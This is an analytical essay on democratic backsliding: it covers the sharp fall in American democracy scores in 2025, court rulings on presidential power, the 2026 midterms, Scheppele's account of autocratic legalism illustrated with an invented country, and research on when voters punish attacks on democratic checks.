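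V-Dem's main measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, scores countries from 0 to 1 on the quality of their elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive. The American score fell 24 percent, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. Nord and colleagues call this the largest one-year fall in American history, and it returned the score to its 1965 level. The United States dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries and is no longer classified as a liberal democracy, though it is still an electoral democracy.

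Most of the fall came from checks and civil liberties. Legislative constraints on the executive dropped from 0.86 to 0.61, a decline of 29 percent, although the source describes it as a third. Judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. The scores for elections did not change because V-Dem's experts rate elections only in election years, so the 2025 index reuses the 2024 ratings.

By V-Dem's measure, a fall this large took about four years under Orbán, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about ten under Erdoğan and under Narendra Modi in India. Hungary is the fairest comparison, since Turkey and India started from lower scores and had less room to fall.

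Other organisations recorded a much smaller decline. The figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026).

| Measure | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Freedom House, *Freedom in the World* | 0 to 100 | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit, Democracy Index | 0 to 10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |

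The gap exists partly because the two indices measure different things. Freedom House rates people's political rights and civil liberties, and most Americans could still vote, publish and protest in 2025. V-Dem gives much more weight to whether Congress restrains the president. A small fall on Freedom House's scale can still be serious. NPR (2026) reports that, among the countries Freedom House rates as free, only Bulgaria and Italy declined as much that year.

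Two other assessments are closer to V-Dem's. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who regularly survey their colleagues, found that experts rated American democracy 54 out of 100 on average in 2025 (Morris, *Experts now rate the U.S. as a "mixed" or "illiberal" democracy*). The experts had given Canada 88 and Mexico 60. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, found American democracy at its lowest level in the 50 years it has measured (Schmitz 2026, *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds*).

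A White House spokeswoman called V-Dem's finding "a ridiculous claim made by an irrelevant, blatantly biased organization", which does not address the dismissals or the withheld money. A better objection is that these scores rest on experts' opinions, and academics who dislike a president may judge him harshly. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, so the score for 2025 may change. The decline seems real to me because every organisation reports it, but the claim that its speed is unprecedented depends heavily on V-Dem.

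### The argument from Article II

Trump's strongest defence is constitutional. Article II of the constitution vests the executive power in the president, and his lawyers argue that he must therefore be able to direct and dismiss everyone who exercises it. Under this theory, which scholars call the unitary executive theory, an agency whose leaders the president cannot dismiss is itself a problem for democracy, because voters can remove the president but not the agency's leaders.

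The Supreme Court considered the theory in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five members with seven-year terms, and the law let a president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled six to three that Congress could not restrict his power to dismiss them. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the decision left almost nothing of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that had protected the leaders of such agencies for nine decades.

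The ruling affects about two dozen agencies, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that these officials "exercise the president's power, not their own". Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in her dissent that the majority had given the president "a power unknown even to the English Crown", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

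*Slaughter* weakens one part of V-Dem's case. In March 2026 Nord and colleagues called the unitary executive theory a fringe doctrine, and three months later six justices accepted its central claim about dismissals. Lawful dismissals can still weaken a check. An FTC commissioner who displeases the president can now lose the post the same day, and the decision passes to the president's office rather than to another independent body.

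The ruling also has limits. On the same day, the court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while her case continues. Mint's *US Supreme Court backs Trump's firing of FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter* reports that the justices cited the central bank's "unique historical tradition". The Article II argument concerns who works for the president, and it gives much less support to withholding money, because the constitution assigns spending to Congress.

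### Defeats in court

The court drew that line clearly in a case about taxes. In 2025 Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the court ruled by six votes to three that the law did not authorise them. According to Mondaq's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), the court reasoned that the constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that a president who claims an unlimited share of it must point to a clear authorisation. Roberts wrote this opinion too, and two of the three justices Trump had appointed joined it.

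Trump called the justices "fools" and "lapdogs", but his administration obeyed their ruling. Customs officers stopped collecting the tariffs four days later, and by August the government had processed nearly $100 billion in refunds, according to Open Magazine's *Why is the US Refunding $100 Billion in Trump Tariffs?* (2026). Hungary's retired judges also won in court, but many of them never recovered their senior posts.

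On the day of the ruling, Trump imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law, which Nord and colleagues describe as circumventing the court. I think that is too harsh. The second law capped the tariff at 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extended it (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs; Temporary Section 122 Surcharge Now Applies*, 2026), whereas the power he had used before had no such limits.

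The administration's record in the lower courts is worse. Nord and colleagues report that it refused to follow some orders and filed misconduct complaints against judges who had ruled against it. On his first day in office, Trump also pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. Still, John Carey, a co-director of Bright Line Watch, told NPR that the American rating might have fallen further without the courts, and that the tariff ruling suggested Trump had not fully captured them.

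### The mandate and the midterms

Trump's supporters also point out that he won the 2024 election, with just under half of the vote, and that his party won both chambers of Congress. A mandate does not rule out executive aggrandizement, but voters did choose a president who had promised to shrink the federal government. His mandate for the wider programme is weaker, because much of it matches Project 2025, a plan from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think-tank, and he distanced himself from that plan during the campaign. According to one tracker that Nord and colleagues cite, about 52 percent of the plan's 320 objectives had been achieved by early 2026.

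Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, called the 2026 midterms the critical test of American elections in the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies* (2026). The opposition Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By early December they had 260 of the 435 House seats, their most since 1993, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. Trump had urged Republicans to treat the vote as a referendum on his record, and he said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the result, according to International Business Times Australia's *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026).

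The Democrats won even though Republican-led state legislatures had redrawn districts in their own party's favour, as the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat notes. But an opposition can win an unfair election if the government is unpopular enough, as Hungary's did in April 2026, and American voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran. The narrowest races are therefore better evidence of fairness than the overall result, and officials counted the votes in them honestly. In Minnesota a Democrat beat a sitting Republican by just over 300 votes out of more than 320,000, and a recount confirmed it. In North Carolina and Tennessee, long-serving Republicans lost by about 330 and 280 votes and conceded. In Istanbul in 2019, by contrast, Turkey's electoral board annulled an opposition victory of about 14,000 votes.

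From 3 January 2027 the Democrats will choose which investigations Congress opens, and they can hold up Trump's appointments in the Senate. They will have less power over laws, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate and Trump can veto those that pass. Before the election he threatened to "veto everything", according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). To override him, the Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

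By Bermeo's definition, the changes of 2025 look to me like executive aggrandizement, because an elected president weakened several checks and gained power from each change. They have not ended American democracy. The courts still rule against the president on matters he cares about, and voters have just ended his party's control of Congress.

### What speed depends on

| | Hungary from 2010 | El Salvador from 2021 | United States from 2025 |
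|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling party's seats | 68% of one chamber | 67% of one chamber, later 90% or more | 53% of the Senate, about half of the House |
| Able to amend the constitution alone | Yes | Only across two parliaments until January 2025, then at once | No |
| Main methods | New laws and constitutional amendments | Dismissal of judges, state of exception | Executive orders, dismissals, withheld money |
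| Highest court | Government chose a majority within three years | Government replaced the constitutional judges in a day | Majority already conservative, still ruled against the president |
| Next national election | Won by the government | Won by the government | Lost by the president's party |

Three countries are too few to prove a general rule, but they suggest how four conditions affect the speed of backsliding. One is unified party control, which matters in all three. A small majority is enough when the leader only wants the legislature to stay out of the way, and Trump managed with a margin of a few seats. A leader who wants to rewrite the constitution or replace judges needs a supermajority, and the checks can fail as soon as one party wins it.

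The American decline could begin in the first week because presidents already commanded a large federal government and had emergency authority under many laws passed by earlier Congresses. Orbán, by contrast, had to pass hundreds of laws to build the system he wanted. An old democracy can therefore decline as quickly as a new one, because its executive may have accumulated powers for decades while officials relied on custom to restrain their use.

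Popularity seems to affect how long the changes last more than how quickly they begin. Bukele could remove term limits because few voters or politicians wanted or dared to oppose him. Trump moved just as quickly without such support, and then his party lost Congress.

The last condition is the number of veto points, meaning institutions that can each block a change on their own. El Salvador had few, and the majority removed the most important one first. The United States has two legislative chambers, courts with judges appointed for life, and fifty states that run their own elections. These did little to stop Trump's executive orders on the day he signed them, but they kept most of his changes out of the constitution and statutes, so the next president can cancel the orders. The exception is *Slaughter*, which the court based on the constitution, so Congress cannot restore the old protections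 with an ordinary law.

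## Why are legal steps hard to oppose one at a time?

When El Salvador's parliament dismissed all five constitutional judges in one evening, nobody could mistake what had happened. Most of the steps in Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey were smaller, such as a new nomination rule, a few extra seats on a court or a broadcasting licence that the government let expire. Opponents objected to many of them and usually lost. Several scholars have supplied parts of an explanation, which fit together like this:

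1. Each step is lawful, because the leader's party has the votes to pass it.
2. Each step resembles a rule in some respected democracy.
3. Courts and outside observers usually review one rule at a time.
4. Most of the harm comes from the way the rules combine.
5. So no single step provokes enough resistance to stop it, and once the combined effect is obvious, the bodies that could have stopped it are too weak.

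### Lawful steps with respectable models

*Autocratic Legalism* (Scheppele, 2018) explains how a leader can dismantle a constitution while obeying the law. The title is Scheppele's term for using an electoral mandate and valid law to remove the constraints that law exists to impose. She distinguishes legalism, under which a law is valid if parliament followed the correct procedure, from constitutionalism, under which it must also respect rights and limits on power. Constitutional courts enforce this stricter standard, so some of these leaders began by disabling the court.

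Landau's *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013) focuses on leaders who amend or replace the constitution, as Fidesz did with amendments that overruled the Constitutional Court. Ozan Varol's concept of stealth authoritarianism (2015) also covers ordinary law, such as libel suits and tax prosecutions, which a government can use against its critics without amending anything. Scheppele describes opponents who lose jobs or homes over technicalities and business owners who receive offers they dare not refuse. She explains that such people seldom win in court because few courts recognise a right to keep a job or to run a business free of inspections.

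Steps described as lawful are sometimes illegal, and often they stand because no court stopped them in time. Venezuela's governing coalition ignored a two-thirds requirement when it enlarged the Supreme Tribunal in 2004. Poland's government, which came to power in 2015 without enough seats to amend the constitution, passed laws that violated it and tried to disable the court that could annul them. Even in Hungary, courts found that forcing judges to retire early violated both the constitution and EU law, but the rulings came too late to restore most of the senior posts.

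Mark Tushnet uses the phrase "constitutional hardball" for moves that follow the written rules but break the unwritten understandings about how to use them. In 2016, for example, the Republican Senate refused to hold a hearing for Barack Obama's Supreme Court nominee. Politicians who aren't would-be autocrats can play hardball too, and Scheppele writes that the new autocrats look like "democrats playing hardball, not like dictators playing softball". Someone responding to a single move often can't tell which kind of politician made it.

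The leader can also defend each step by pointing to practice abroad. Scheppele's *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* goes through Venezuela's 1999 constitution clause by clause and finds a defence for nearly everything. The constitution abolished the Senate, but many democracies have one chamber. It ended public funding for parties, but the United States provides little or none. It let the president call a vote to recall a legislator, which is unusual, but international advisers on constitutions accept recall votes in principle. Together these clauses left the president facing a single chamber, whose members he could threaten with recall, and an opposition with less money.

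Scheppele calls such borrowed clauses "worst practices", because each exists in some respectable country and critics who attack it risk being accused of double standards. In 2020, Poland's government defended its "muzzle law" on disciplining judges this way, presenting it as normal in countries such as France (Verfassungsblog 2020). Dixon and Landau (2021) observe that liberal constitutional norms no longer only constrain would-be authoritarians, but also give them ideas and justifications.

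### What the comparison leaves out

Scheppele's *The rule of law and the Frankenstate: Why governance checklists do not work* (2013) named the result a Frankenstate because, like Frankenstein's creature, it is assembled from parts that functioned where they came from. A checklist can show whether each part is normal, but not what else made it safe in its original country.

Scheppele's best example is Hungary's electoral law. After 2011, Hungary allowed constituencies of quite unequal size, as Germany does. Germany cancels most of the effect by distributing party-list seats so that each party's total matches its share of the national vote. Hungary did not distribute its list seats this way, and it also rewarded the winner's surplus votes, a feature Scheppele traces to Italy. American politicians draw districts to favour their own party, but fifty states do so separately, and the districts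 must be almost equal in size. A government that draws the whole national map in its own favour and makes its opponents' districts larger escapes the limits of both the German and American systems. Scheppele writes that it can then "steal an election", though in Hungary the map probably only enlarged majorities that Fidesz would have had anyway.

Some reforms also have two plausible readings. Turkey and then Hungary each enlarged its constitutional court and, at about the same time, let individuals bring complaints to it. More complaints mean more work, so the courts might have needed the extra judges. Critics who called this court-packing had to explain why the workload didn't justify the new seats.

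The other theories mostly concern the legal form of the steps, but Haggard and Kaufman argue that their small size also has effects over time. Each breach strengthens the executive and makes the next one easier. Ambiguous steps also disorient people, especially when the steps are popular, and many do not see the danger until it is too late to respond. Scheppele suggests that people learned to recognise dictatorship from Hitler and Stalin and are waiting for tanks and mass arrests. Few follow changes to a court's jurisdiction. Her account fits Hungary much better than El Salvador, where police made mass arrests and most voters approved.

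Legal steps are hardest to oppose when they are technical and introduced separately, but some single steps do provoke strong resistance. Chávez and Correa met little international criticism for their new constitutions until they tried to lift presidential term limits. Venezuelans at first voted the change down. Correa, facing polls in which 80 percent of Ecuadorians disapproved, did not stand in 2017. Term limits are easy to understand and constitutional advisers broadly agree on them, so trying to lift them was enough to raise the alarm quickly. In 2017, Poland's government proposed three bills on the judiciary together, and protests led the president to veto two of them.

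### Three rules and one court

An invented country shows how harmless rules can combine. Its constitutional court has 11 judges, who serve until they are 70. Parliament has 100 members, and electing a judge takes 67 votes. The governing coalition has 60 seats, exactly enough to amend the constitution. The court can annul both laws and amendments. Four of the judges are 69, 68, 67 and 66, two are 65, and the other five are in their fifties.

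A government might propose that judges retire at 65, that parliament elect them by simple majority, and that the court stop reviewing constitutional amendments. Each rule has a precedent in an established democracy. Most judges in Japan retire at 65, a simple majority of the United States Senate confirms Supreme Court justices, and France's Constitutional Council declines to review amendments.

| Rules adopted | Judges the government can choose alone in a four-year term | What still restrains it |
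|---|---|---|
| Retirement at 65 | 0 | Each replacement needs seven opposition votes |
| Election by simple majority | 4 | The other seven judges are a majority |
| No review of amendments | 0 | The court can annul any ordinary law |
| Retirement at 65 and election by simple majority | 6 | The sitting judges can annul the retirement rule first |
| All three | 6, in the first year | Nothing inside the court |

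With only the simple-majority rule, the government fills four seats one by one, as the judges aged 66 to 69 reach 70. Adding the lower retirement age empties six seats at once, but the judges who would lose their jobs can still review the rule. If the government first makes the third change, ending the review of amendments, it can write the new retirement age into the constitution, and the six judges have to leave without being able to rule on it.

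The order of the steps also matters for the opposition, because the change that looks most technical comes first, when the court is still independent and nobody has lost a job. To stop it, the judges would have to annul a rule that France has had for decades. But amending the French constitution usually takes the votes of several parties, while this coalition, like Hungary's, can amend its own constitution alone.

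By the end of the first year, judges chosen by the government hold a six-to-five majority on the court that will hear any challenge to a new media law or electoral map. A judge appointed at 50 will serve for 15 years, almost four parliamentary terms. If the opposition wins the next election with 55 seats, it can pass ordinary laws, which those six judges can annul, but it cannot change the constitution back. The six may turn out to be independent, as two of Trump's appointees did in the tariff case. The three rules give the government a new chance to create a compliant court, but whether it gets one depends on whom it picks.

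### Remedies that look at the whole

The obvious remedy is to judge each new rule together with those already in force. Roznai, Dixon and Landau (2023) did this in *Judicial Reform or Abusive Constitutionalism in Israel* for changes affecting Israel's Supreme Court. Israel has a single legislative chamber and no federal system, so the court is one of its few strong checks. They judged the changes "abusive" or "proto-abusive", partly because of the damage they could do if combined with further limits on the court's power and independence.

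In the invented country, a court applying this test would uphold the first two rules and reject the last, whichever it was, so the outcome would depend on the order in which the government introduced them. The government would call that arbitrary and complain that "proto-abusive" condemns a law partly for what someone might do later. The test is fairest when most of the rules are already in place, but by then the government may have replaced the judges who would apply it. An outside body such as the Venice Commission can still examine the whole pattern, as it did in Hungary in 2013, but it cannot annul laws.

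Tiered amendment rules make some parts of a constitution harder to change than others. If changing the rules on judges took 80 votes in the invented parliament, the coalition would need 20 from the opposition, and the plan would fail at the start. This works only if repealing the higher threshold requires the same 80 votes, unlike Hungary's four-fifths rule, which two-thirds could repeal. Tiers also don't prevent changes that require no amendment, such as Hungary's state advertising or the American dismissals of inspectors general. And they protect abusive rules in the higher tier too, so a successor would need 80 votes to undo one.

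Some constitutions contain clauses that no majority may change, usually on basic matters such as democracy or human dignity. Courts in several countries also annul amendments that conflict with the constitution's basic principles, even where the text does not mention such a power. Landau considers this doctrine either difficult to use or easy to evade. It would be difficult to use in the invented country, because a retirement age of 65 does not violate a guarantee of democracy on any ordinary reading. A leader can also evade these limits by replacing the whole constitution, as Chávez did through a constituent assembly, or by choosing the judges who will apply them.

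Huq and Ginsburg (2018) reached a similar conclusion about the United States. They found that its constitutional safeguards against gradual decline were weak and thought the near future of its democracy depended more on political leaders and popular resistance than on institutions.

### Should judges overrule voters?

Two of these remedies would let judges block changes that elected representatives, and sometimes voters, have approved. *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective* accepts Landau's diagnosis but calls his solutions "needlessly conservative" because they would nearly abandon constituent assemblies, which are one way for citizens to write their own constitution and pursue just change. Critics could cite Ecuador on either side of this dispute, since Correa's assembly wrote a constitution that both expanded rights and strengthened the president.

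Judges also do not reliably defend democracy. Landau and Dixon (2020), in *Abusive Judicial Review*, document courts that banned opposition parties, abolished presidential term limits and suppressed legislatures that the opposition had won, as Venezuela's tribunal did after 2015. Even independent judges may overreach. *European Frankenstein Constitutionalism* (2024) applies Scheppele's image to the EU's Court of Justice, arguing that its rulings on the EU treaty's founding values add foreign elements to member states' constitutions and damage them as a whole.

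This objection is weaker against tiered rules, because they give the veto to opposition legislators, whom voters also elected. The mandate argument still applies to these rules.

### The mandate argument

Elected leaders who remove checks usually argue that voters chose their government, while nobody elected the judges and regulators who obstruct it. They add that earlier governments appointed these officials under a constitution that an earlier majority wrote, so keeping the old rules also favours one side. Orbán's coalition made its version of this argument in 2010, in a declaration that public buildings had to display. It called the election "a successful revolution in the polling booth".

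Winning an election does not by itself justify removing checks, even though they carry the choices of past majorities, some of which had little claim to respect. Chávez campaigned on a promise of a new constitution, while Scheppele notes that Fidesz did not mention constitutional reform in its 2010 campaign. Chávez therefore had the better mandate, but it did not protect Venezuelan voters from what followed.

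Scheppele's main reply is that a democracy has to be able to continue. Today's majority may decide policy, but it may not remove what a later majority would need in order to replace it, such as independent courts, competing parties, a varied press and neutral election officials. She would let a government loosen such constraints only if supermajorities supported the change over a sustained period and respected those who disagreed. It is unclear whether to measure a supermajority by seats or by votes. Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats after four elections in a row but never came near two-thirds of the votes. Votes are the better measure, since a government that writes the electoral law can design it to produce a supermajority of seats.

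The mandate defence is weakest when it is used to justify entrenchment. A leader who thinks the latest election authorises the winner to remove old appointees has no consistent reason to protect his own appointees from the next winner. Péter Magyar's government took office in Hungary on 9 May 2026 with a constitutional supermajority, yet, as Scheppele writes in Verfassungsblog, it still has to confront veto players whom Orbán left in place. This supports Scheppele's claim in *The opportunism of populists and the defense of constitutional liberalism* (2019) that such leaders, Orbán above all, are not seriously committed to rule by the people. However, Orbán did leave office when he lost, which is some evidence against her claim.

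### Is "backsliding" a name for policies its users dislike?

Bugaric (2025) writes in *The Constitution Against the People* that constitutional scholars often view populism from the political centre and treat both left-wing and right-wing populism as a disease of democracy. On that view, a left-wing government that challenges banks and old elites can look like a threat before it has weakened any check on its power.

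Dixon and Landau try to avoid this with a narrow test that people with very different politics can accept. In *Democracy and Abusive Constitutional Change*, a change is abusive only if it intentionally attacks a "democratic minimum core" centred on elections. For example, many liberals reject the narrow definition of the family in Hungary's Fourth Amendment, but it would not count as abusive because it leaves voters as able to remove the government as before. The drawback is late detection, as with Waldner and Lust's stricter definition, since none of the three rules in the invented country touches an election.

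Scheppele also argues for separating a leader's ideology from the use of law to concentrate power. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* questions whether the two can always be separated, because some governments use the law more to remake society according to an ideology than to increase the leader's own power. In such cases, disputes about values and disputes about checks on power may be the same.

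Legal form cannot settle the matter. *Healing Liberal Democracies* (Dixon and Landau, 2022) points out that leaders who erode a democracy and successors who repair it use the same amendments, statutes and executive decisions. Imagining the parties swapped is a better safeguard against bias. Supporters of the government in the invented country can ask whether they would accept the same three rules if their opponents held the 60 seats and were about to choose six judges. Critics can ask whether they would accept the rules if a party they admire were in that position.

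## When do voters punish attacks on checks?

Most voters judge a breach of the rules more leniently when their own party commits it. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, measured the size of this bias and how many votes a candidate loses by attacking courts, the press or fair elections. Voters' response matters most where a leader has already disabled the courts and parliament, because only voters can then remove the leader peacefully.

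### What an undemocratic position costs

More than 85 percent of Americans agree, when asked directly, that democracy is better than any other form of government. To find out what people would give up for it, Graham and Svolik asked a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018 to make 16 choices each between two invented candidates for a state legislature. They randomly varied the candidates' age, gender, race, profession, experience, party, and economic and social policies.

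In seven of the choices, one candidate also had an undemocratic position, such as saying that the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. The opponent had a neutral one, such as having served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. In four other choices, both candidates had neutral positions, and the remaining five tested variations on the design. Everything else about the candidates was random, so any systematic difference in votes between the seven choices and the four neutral ones must come from the undemocratic position.

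| Type of contest or voter | Vote share the undemocratic candidate lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All contests | 11.7 |
| Voters who saw little policy difference between the candidates | 12.9 |
| Voters who saw the largest policy differences | 3.0 |
| Both candidates from the same party | 13.3 |
| Candidates from different parties | 10.4 |
| Different parties, with platforms like those in real elections | 3.5 |

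Partisans were more forgiving of their own side. When neither candidate held an undemocratic position, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate, compared with 54.8 percent when that candidate held one. This means that about 13 percent of those who would otherwise have backed their party did not. Strong partisans were less than half as likely to punish their own candidate as people who leaned towards the other party. Democrats and Republicans behaved much alike. Graham and Svolik estimate that voters discount a violation by about half when their own party commits it.

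The penalty also depended on the violation. Candidates lost 16.1 points for wanting to prosecute journalists who would not reveal their sources and 14.1 for wanting to ignore court rulings. They lost only 10.5 for the position closest to executive aggrandizement, which was that the governor should rule by executive order if opposing legislators refused to cooperate. They lost more points for having been convicted of underpaying taxes than for any of these positions.

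Graham and Svolik base their most pessimistic conclusion on the 3.5-point loss in the table's last row. Each voter who switches candidates narrows the lead by two votes, so losing 3.5 percent of the vote can overturn a lead of at most 6.9 points. Only 5.1 percent of U.S. House districts were that close in 2016, and 15.2 percent in 2018. Elsewhere, they argue, the majority party's candidate could openly violate a democratic principle and still win. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the estimate runs from a gain of 2.6 points to a loss of 9.5. If the loss were 9.5 points, a violation could overturn a lead of 19 points, and far fewer politicians would be safe.

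Choosing an imaginary candidate also has no consequences for the respondent, so surveys may overstate how much voters punish real ones. Incerti pooled experiments on corruption and found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 points in surveys but none in field experiments, which test how information affects real elections. Part of that gap may exist because the information in some field experiments reached few voters. Graham and Svolik reduced the temptation to give a respectable answer by placing the undemocratic position among many other details, but their respondents were still choosing between imaginary candidates.

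### A test in Montana

Graham and Svolik also studied a real election that resembled an experiment. The day before Montana's special House election in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a *Guardian* reporter who kept asking him about health care. Officials had already received more than 90 percent of the absentee ballots, so most absentee voters had chosen before the assault, while in-person voters could take it into account.

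Graham and Svolik compared how far absentee and election-day voters in 87 precincts had moved since November 2016. Gianforte lost 3.6 points among election-day voters because of the assault. Their estimates imply a loss of about 8 points in a precinct that had split evenly in 2016 and no loss where three-quarters had voted Republican. Since 73 percent of Montana's ballots were absentee, he probably lost about one point overall because of the assault, and he won by six.

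The pattern fits the experiment, since voters in partisan places were the most forgiving. But an assault is easy to understand and condemn, and a voter who punishes one might not notice a new rule for nominating judges.

### Why polarisation protects the incumbent

Svolik had earlier built a model in which every voter values democracy and many still vote for a leader who damages it. Place voters on a line from 0 to 1 according to the policies they prefer, with the incumbent at 0 and the challenger at 1. Each voter loses the square of the distance between their own position and the winner's. If the incumbent violates democratic rules, every voter who ends up with the incumbent loses a further 0.2. A voter at position *x* stays with the incumbent if

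*x*² + 0.2 ≤ (1 − *x*)²

which simplifies to *x* ≤ 0.4. Without the violation the dividing line would be 0.5, so only voters between 0.4 and 0.5 switch. A voter at 0.2 dislikes the violation just as much, but would lose 0.64 under the challenger and only 0.24 under the incumbent.

If voters are spread evenly along the line, 10 percent of them switch. If the country is instead polarised, so that only a fifth of voters lie between 0.3 and 0.7, again spread evenly, the stretch from 0.4 to 0.5 holds 5 percent of voters. The same violation then loses the incumbent half as many votes. An incumbent who would otherwise win 57 percent, perhaps because of a strong economy, would lose with 47 percent in the first country but win with 52 percent in the second.

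Polarised candidates have the same effect as polarised voters. If the incumbent moves to −0.5 and the challenger to 1.5, only voters between 0.45 and 0.5 switch, even though no voter has changed position. Respondents in the experiment also punished violations less when the candidates' platforms were further apart.

The model covers leaders who tilt elections. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review of ten recent formal models, finds it less certain whether polarisation also helps leaders who expand their powers. The models it compares give different answers, partly because voters in some of them do not know what the leader intends.

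### Voters who see no violation

In Svolik's model, everyone who excuses a violation knows that it is one. One to three weeks before their experiment, Graham and Svolik checked this by asking respondents to rate the practices it would include. The vast majority called them undemocratic.

*Rationalizing Democracy* (Krishnarajan 2023) argues that people can avoid choosing between policy and democracy by changing their view of what is democratic. According to DRG Links' *Trade-offs between democratic principles and instrumental gains*, Krishnarajan found that people in 22 democracies saw a politician's undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it came with a policy they wanted, and democratic behaviour as undemocratic when they disliked the policy. Graham and Svolik's check cannot rule this out, because their respondents rated the practices before seeing which candidate would adopt them. Someone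 may sincerely condemn ignoring court rulings in general, then find a good reason for it when a governor they favour does it over immigration.

Some voters also give courts little weight in their idea of democracy. An experiment in Poland by Wunsch, Jacob and Derksen, described by PoliSciData, found that people's ideas of democracy affect whether they recognise a violation and punish it. In the United States, Grossman and colleagues described to respondents a governor who improperly appointed a judge to a state supreme court. According to Grillo and colleagues, some respondents accepted the appointment even from a governor of the opposing party, provided the governor had won a majority. These voters seem to accept the mandate argument on principle, so exposing a leader's partisan motives would not change their minds.

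Other voters accept violations as self-defence. *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (Braley, Lenz and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that people tolerate violations partly because they expect their opponents to undermine democracy first. A leader can easily encourage that belief, since an opposition that threatens to reverse a court-packing law will look as if it plans to pack the court itself.

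Voters can also fail to notice democratic decline when their own side holds power. Latin American surveys in *Fiddling While Democracy Burns* show that people who did not support the president's party rated their institutions partly according to how democratic the country was, while the ratings of people who had voted for the president had no connection with its level of democracy. So a leader's own voters, whose defection would hurt the leader most, are the least likely to see a reason to defect.

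### Disapproval without defection

Voters may disapprove of cheating by their own party without voting for the other side. Aarslew (2026), in *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments*, asked Americans to imagine that their party had won an election by cheating. The share who would vote for the other party next time rose by only about 6 points, but warmth towards their own party fell by 28 points on a 100-point scale. The effects were smaller for gerrymandering, and only 2 percent more would switch. Aarslew takes this as evidence that cheating weakens a party's base even when the base keeps voting for it.

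Republicans punished the cheating mainly when Fox News reported it, and Democrats when MSNBC did. The difference was small, and Aarslew treats it as suggestive. If it is real, it would give governments another reason to capture the media, since controlling the outlets their own supporters trust would silence the critics best able to persuade them.

Researchers also disagree about how much defection is enough to prevent democratic decline. In *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline*, Scoggins (2022) reanalysed similar experiments and concluded that in long-standing democracies enough partisans defect to make decline highly unlikely. He found decline more plausible in new democracies with a dominant leader. In his own experiment in the Philippines, shortly before the 2022 presidential election, 67 percent of the incumbent's supporters stayed loyal to an undemocratic candidate.

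The decline of American democracy in 2025 makes the reassuring half of that conclusion hard to accept. Voters willing to defect can do so only at elections, and Trump had nearly two years before the midterms. The threat of losing their votes apparently did not deter him.

### Uncertainty, relief and popularity

Grillo and colleagues review models that offer further reasons why voters may let a leader weaken checks. In one, by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, voters do not know whether the leader is an ideologue, who wants new powers only to change policy, or a closet autocrat, who wants power for its own sake. Both can propose the same reform, so voters cannot tell from the proposal which type the leader is.

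A numerical case shows how much trust matters. Current policy stands at 0, which the challenger would keep, and a voter would prefer 0.4. A reform of size *r* lets the leader move policy as far as *r*, and the leader goes all the way. If the leader is an autocrat, the voter also loses *r*². With *p* as the probability that the leader is an autocrat, the voter accepts reforms up to

*r* = (2 × 0.4) / (1 + *p*)

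A voter certain that the leader is an ideologue accepts a reform of up to 0.8, twice the change they wanted. A voter who thinks the leader is equally likely to be an ideologue or an autocrat accepts up to 0.53, and one certain that the leader is an autocrat accepts up to 0.4. The model therefore predicts that citizens of old democracies, who find backsliding hard to imagine, will approve larger reforms and may regret it later. It also predicts that suspicious voters will sometimes reject a reform they would have liked.

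In Grillo and Prato's model, voters expect the worst when a leader attacks a check. If the leader then uses the new powers mildly, voters feel relief and may reward the leader more than if the attack had never happened. Voters who are more attached to democracy feel more fear and more relief, so strong democratic values can encourage such attacks. Polarisation can discourage them, because voters who care mostly about policy feel less of both. The model fits leaders with moderate aims, but it does not explain Orbán, Chávez or Erdoğan, who kept and used most of the powers they took.

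Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik argue that a party is less likely to restrain a charismatic leader, because removing the leader would probably make it lose the next election. Their model therefore predicts more backsliding under popular leaders. In Luo and Przeworski's model, both popular and unpopular leaders may backslide. Voters keep a popular leader who tilts the rules because they doubt that anyone else would be better. An unpopular leader expects to lose a fair vote and can stay in office only through manipulation. Bukele fits the popular case, and Maduro in 2024 the unpopular one.

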